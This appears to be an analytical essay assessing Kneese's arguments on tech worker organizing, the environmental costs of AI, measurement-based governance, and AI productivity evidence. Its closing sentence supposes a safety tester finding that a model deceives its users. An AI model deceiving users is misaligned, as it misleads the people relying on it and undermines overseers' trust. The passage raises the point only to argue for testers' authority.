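Kneese looks to two older campaigns for guidance. In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer, responded to threatened layoffs with a plan of more than 200 pages for what they called socially useful products. Its 150 ideas included wind turbines and a battery-driven car. Despite the workers' good ideas and detailed knowledge of production, management could refuse the plan, and the company never implemented it. The plan still inspired workers in other countries.

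The Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition had more success. It formed after Fairchild Semiconductor contaminated drinking water in South San Jose with a solvent used to clean microchips. Immigrant women who made electronics were also getting cancer, which Kneese attributes to the chemicals they worked with. Unions joined residents, environmental groups and public health leaders in the coalition, which helped bring in stricter regulation. In *Charting the Course*, Melissa Gregg, Kneese's former manager at Intel, writes of "substantial regulatory achievements" from this period. The coalition could go to the government, so it didn't need the chipmakers' consent.

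Three Amazon engineers did something similar on June 3, 2026, when they testified under their own names at a Seattle city council hearing on data centers. One, Patrick Schloesser, contrasted the company's plan to spend $200 billion in a year with its layoffs of 30,000 corporate employees, and proposed that companies making large cuts pay a tax to fund city jobs. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Big Tech is desperate’* that the council voted for a yearlong moratorium on new data centers.

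It is hard to say how much the engineers contributed, because proposals for five large complexes had already caused a public outcry. The vote also had little effect on Amazon, which said it had no plans to build in the city. But the company's spokesperson said it respected its colleagues' right to voice their opinions, a milder response than the one in 2020.

### How well organizing works

Climate campaigns may lead to labor organizing even when they win little for the climate. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found that social activism at a tech company made activism over pay and conditions more likely six months to a year later. They think this happens because employees who protest together come to trust each other and also come into conflict with management. The delay makes it less likely that the labor disputes caused the social activism, but unpopular management could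 still cause both. Amazon roughly fits the pattern, since its employees' climate group now also campaigns about layoffs.

For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 American organizers from 28 workplaces. Some had won higher salaries, better healthcare and more job security, while others had lost everything they built. At one company, management offered every employee a buyout after a round of layoffs, and so many people accepted that the union dissolved. At a startup, investors withdrew their money once the union campaign became public, and managers told the staff that voting for the union would probably kill the company.

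The researchers found many of their interviewees through the Tech Workers Coalition and at an organizing conference, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The interviews therefore leave out most people who never tried to organize. But they do show that American labor law, under which unions usually have to win recognition one company at a time, is poorly suited to an industry where takeovers and mass layoffs are common.

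Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft since the 1980s and counted 153, with a peak in the late 2010s. The most common were leaks to the press and quiet internal protests such as petitions, at 33 each. Abdalla considers this resistance moderate compared with earlier labor movements. He also thinks it has become less effective, partly because companies retaliate more and now sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from employees. He acknowledges that the later decline in reported actions may reflect what newspapers chose to cover.

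### Do engineers and contractors want the same things?

Kneese's hopes for the movement depend on well-paid employees acting together with cleaners, delivery workers and data labelers. At the launch event she said that coders belong to the working class even if they make $300,000 a year, because they work for a living and aren't billionaires. They do work for a living, but that doesn't give them the same interests as contractors. One contractor told Sum and colleagues about earning a third as much as the person across the desk for the same work. When a project's budget is fixed, paying contractors less may leave more money for engineers.

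Location divides workers too. One organizer blamed a lost union vote partly on the campaign's failure to involve colleagues abroad, whom American law excludes from the bargaining unit. Managers then portrayed the union as hostile to those colleagues.

Job loss is the concern that tech employees and contractors share most. At Google, more than 2,000 employees signed a petition in 2025 for better severance and for voluntary buyouts before any layoffs, according to the New York Times article *Despite Crackdown on Activism, Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights*. Amazon's engineers fear that they are building systems that will make much of their work unnecessary, according to a November 2026 Financial Times report summarized by Faisal (2026) in *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning to Slow Its AI Data-Centre*. Many data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had the same fear.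 But protecting one group's jobs can mean cutting the other's, and contractors are usually easier to dismiss.

Engineers can still support people whose interests differ from theirs. The organizers of Google's 2018 walkout of 20,000 employees included contractors in their demands. A logistics worker interviewed by Sum and colleagues welcomed office workers' support for a union campaign, though this person didn't identify as a tech worker and had noticed that office staff got childcare benefits that logistics staff didn't. Such support probably lasts longer when better-paid employees ask for something that costs them a little, such as equal benefits.

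Make Amazon Pay, an international campaign that called protests for November 27, 2026, includes tech workers alongside warehouse, delivery and garment workers. The victories it lists include union recognition for warehouse workers in Canada and a national agreement in Italy that limits surveillance. It doesn't credit any of its victories to engineers.

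## What the argument means for AI governance

Many proposals for governing AI ask companies to measure the harm they do and publish the results. Kneese's central claim about governance is that this changes little unless someone has the power to act on the measurements. In her 2023 report, she asked whether transparency helps when there is "no one empowered to change workflows and systems".

### The developer who cannot choose

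Her clearest example is a developer training an AI model. The emissions from a training run are roughly the electricity it uses multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide that power plants emit per kilowatt-hour. "Carbon-aware" software shows the developer when and where that intensity is lowest. A run that needs 100,000 kilowatt-hours causes 50 tonnes of emissions at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 20 tonnes if the developer waits until the intensity falls to 200 grams.

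BLOOM, a language model from the AI company Hugging Face, has a smaller carbon footprint than GPT-3 partly because of cleaner electricity, according to Kneese. But developers don't always get to wait for cleaner electricity. Waiting may delay a product or leave expensive chips idle, so managers who care most about cost, performance and release dates have reason to refuse. The developer then has to train the model knowing how much carbon that decision adds. At the Data & Society event in December 2025, Kneese said that people building carbon-aware tools at startups had also struggled to get management's approval.

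Even a developer who can choose when to train a model may not achieve much. Kneese (2024) points out in *Measuring AI's Environmental Impacts Requires Empirical Research and Standards* that training at cleaner hours doesn't necessarily cut total emissions if demand for energy keeps growing. The hour with the lowest carbon emissions may also be a bad time for water use.

Someone at the company does have the power to wait, but the people with the information and the people with the authority have different priorities. Employees could organize to get a say over training schedules. A government could also tax the emissions, which would give the manager a reason to wait without changing who decides. Kneese emphasizes organizing more, although she also wants regulation.

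### From the 2023 recommendations to impact assessments

Kneese ended the 2023 report with five recommendations. She wanted reformers to put employee-led movements at the center, connect them with the labor movement and with workers across the supply chain, and draw on the expertise of grassroots groups outside tech, policy and academia. She also wanted them to assess a system's whole life cycle and to start their analysis from the Global South. These recommendations cover whom to listen to and organize with, but include no specific law, agency or penalty. The Critical Carbon Computing Collective (2023), a group that Kneese writes with, called more directly for "firmer external regulations" alongside stronger measures inside companies.

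At the December 2025 event, Kneese was asked for two recommendations for tech workers and chose counter data and broader coalitions. Counter data is evidence that affected people gather to challenge or complete companies' published figures. For example, a data center's operator might report its water and electricity use, while its neighbors record the noise, the air quality and their own health problems. Kneese wants the coalitions to cross borders because a company that meets resistance in the United States may build in Mexico, Chile or Argentina instead, perhaps in a place with less political power to object.

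Counter data needs checking as much as company data does. A neighbor's log is good evidence of noise and diesel fumes. But Kneese also mentions cancer and miscarriages, and linking those to a data center would require comparing the area with similar places that don't have one.

Participatory impact assessment is a more formal way to collect this kind of evidence. It examines whom a system could harm and how, and it involves those people in the work. Kneese led Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which develops methods for such assessments. Under her successor, Meg Young, the lab published a toolkit for assessments along with accounts of its pilots, according to Data & Society's *Annual Report* for 2025. Young also co-wrote a primer on how residents can influence the technology that public bodies buy. Involving residents at that stage is useful because a city can attach conditions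 to a contract or refuse to sign it.

*A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts* (Kneese and Strubell 2025), a policy memo on data centers, gives the fullest list of what Kneese would ask of companies and governments. Under its proposals, the law would require data center operators to report regularly on their resource use and other effects. Companies that offer AI models to the public would report what people use them for, in aggregate, so that officials could see which uses consume the most energy. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a consortium that included community groups as well as companies and researchers. It would hold workshops in areas with many data centers and pay participants. Kneese and Strubell estimate that the consortium's framework and a database of AI uses would cost about $5 million over two years. Governments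 would then use the results to decide which projects deserve tax breaks and other incentives.

The workshops are the weakest part of this plan by Kneese's own test, because residents could speak but would not make the decisions. The conditions on incentives have more force because an operator could lose money by ignoring them. Data & Society's *The Hidden Costs of AI* goes further and argues that residents should determine what gets built and where. Kneese's fellowship at the University of Virginia may help them do so. The UVA Environmental Institute says she and her colleagues will study how communities have negotiated with tech companies and local governments, and turn the cases into a playbook.

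The memo proposes measuring the number, type and duration of the jobs that data centers create. Surprisingly, given Kneese's earlier work, it does not propose measuring the pay or conditions of data workers.

### Measurement, voters and conflicting interests

Regulators can't enforce a limit on something that nobody measures. Jhaveri and Palat (2025) argue in *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* that without standard metrics, policymakers can't track AI's use of resources accurately or manage it. Labor rules also depend on measurement. To enforce a minimum wage for data workers, an inspector needs to know how many hours they spend waiting for tasks.

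Kneese accepts much of this. She wrote in her 2023 report that developers and managers need data to make informed decisions, and in 2024 she supported a bill in Congress that would have had NIST develop standards for measuring AI's environmental effects. She argues that measurement is necessary but not enough, which is hard to dispute.

Kneese may still underrate what disclosure can do for organizers. Eliza Pan of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice told the Data & Society audience that Amazon's public climate pledge has helped the group recruit colleagues who don't usually think about power, because the group only has to ask Amazon to keep its promise. Getting companies to disclose anything can also take political power. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made data center operators share more information.

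Employee movements also have no mandate from voters. The Amazon employees who signed the 2025 letter didn't want the company's AI used for mass deportation, a policy that the elected president had campaigned on. People who agree with them might feel differently if engineers elsewhere tried to block a contract for enforcing environmental law. Executives aren't elected either, and employees who refuse to build something can say they are deciding about their own work. That defense is weaker when they demand a say in what the company does for everyone else. The Seattle moratorium avoided this problem because the engineers only testified, and elected council members voted.

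Workers' interests can also conflict with those of residents or users. Construction workers may want a data center that its neighbors oppose, and passengers benefit from low fares that drivers would like to raise. Kneese cites researcher Becky Kazansky's example of mining, where AI and automation save energy but put miners out of work. A coalition gives these groups a place to negotiate. In her recommendations, however, Kneese asks reformers to center both employees and grassroots groups without saying who should prevail when the two disagree.

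### Is AI a way to discipline labor?

At the December 2025 event, Kneese said tech workers were under pressure to raise their productivity and show that "this AI con" does what companies claim. She called replacing well-paid coders a fantasy and "a way of disciplining labor" by making people who had felt secure feel precarious. Pan said Amazon's teams were shrinking while deadlines got shorter, and that managers told employees to make up the difference with AI. Some were working 12-hour days.

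The claim about a con doesn't fit the evidence from 2026 very well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into its software. The researchers compared each of 802 developers' output before and after adopting AI. Their comparison group was colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

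Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase reflects changes across the whole company, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised output by about 46 percent. They didn't randomize who used AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. They did work more outside normal hours, but extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

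*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI coding tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, led developers to save 180 percent more code changes and work on 50 percent more projects, but publish only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions of a program. The researchers think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and launch the product.

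They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had grown but their total use in the first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, so it can't show whether the extra code benefited customers of the company that He and colleagues studied.

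Still, 30 percent more releases is a real gain. Kneese would be right to say that users have received much less than the coding figures suggest, but that doesn't make the productivity a con. She also spoke four months before the company in the first study reached its target, and coding tools have improved since both studies ended.

AI can raise output and still weaken workers' bargaining position, because their leverage depends partly on how hard they are to replace. Suppose ten engineers each build ten features a year, and AI lets each build twenty. If the company wants 120 features, it needs only six of them. Each of the six is twice as productive as before, but four former colleagues could do the same job, so asking for a raise is riskier. If the company wants 200 features, it keeps all ten, and AI doesn't weaken their position in this way.

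The two studies suggest different answers to this. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are strong complements, meaning that one is of limited use without more of the other. That should make the people who review code more valuable. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the company handled the extra work mostly with software. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterward, so by that rough measure it could manage with less human review. Neither study measured wages, layoffs or workers' ability to organize.

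The strongest evidence that AI is used to discipline workers is how employers treat staff who don't use it. As He and colleagues note, Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, and Pan said Amazon was starting to monitor how often its corporate employees used AI. Such threats can discipline workers even if the tools are ineffective, so Kneese could drop the claim that AI is a con and keep the claim that it is used for discipline.

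It is harder to show that companies invested in AI to weaken labor. Kneese says that mass layoffs began before ChatGPT and that companies wanted to undo what workers had gained early in the pandemic. Schneider similarly argues in *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story* that tech leaders moved to the political right because they wanted more power over their workers. But tech valuations also fell after the pandemic boom, and companies that had overhired would have cut jobs anyway.

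Kneese describes the wider political change as a shift from "techlash", the backlash against tech companies in the late 2010s, to "tech fash", short for tech fascism. Huber, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) credit her with the phrase in *From Tech Lash to Tech Fash* and used it as the theme of a workshop on what a decade of organizing could teach people facing a more hostile industry. The phrase describes the change in political mood well enough, but it doesn't explain why a particular company cut its staff.

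### Existential risk and attention to the climate

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that the threat from AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He had just left Google to speak freely about AI's risks. Kneese objected that concern about AI as an existential threat, one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, draws attention away from the climate. She argued that remarks like Hinton's can help steer money, press coverage and regulators' time toward AI.

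Hinton was more careful than Kneese's account suggests. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he calls climate change "a huge risk too" and says he wouldn't want to devalue it. Kneese writes that he considers it the easier problem to solve. He did say that it is easy to recommend a remedy for climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, whereas nobody knows what to recommend for AI. But that doesn't mean climate change is easier to solve, because it can be very hard to get people to adopt a known remedy.

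Worrying about catastrophic risks from AI need not make people worry less about its immediate harms. The best test of a similar claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the next, larger experiment found no such effect.

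These results are evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe makes the public forget AI's present harms. They are much weaker evidence against Kneese's version of the claim, because the article compares concerns about different harms from AI, not concern about AI with concern about the climate, and it records what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Kneese was also worried about funders, journalists and regulators, who have limited budgets and time and may well have to choose between issues. But she doesn't show that they neglected the climate because of concern about existential risk.

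In December 2025, Kneese said that tech executives now dismiss their net-zero targets as a "moonshot" and say that investing in AI is too important. Her remarks suggest that the race to build AI is the more likely distraction from the climate, and someone who fears existential risk may want to slow that race as much as she does.

Kneese returned to the subject in her 2024 essay, writing that AI's contributions to climate change "are its real existential risk". She has said little about AI safety since. The 2025 memo by Kneese and Strubell mentions it only in the name of the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium, which they cite as a precedent for their own. Neither the memo nor her remarks at the December event discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Her argument about measurement would apply there too, because a safety tester who finds that a model deceives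 its users can do little without the authority to delay the launch.
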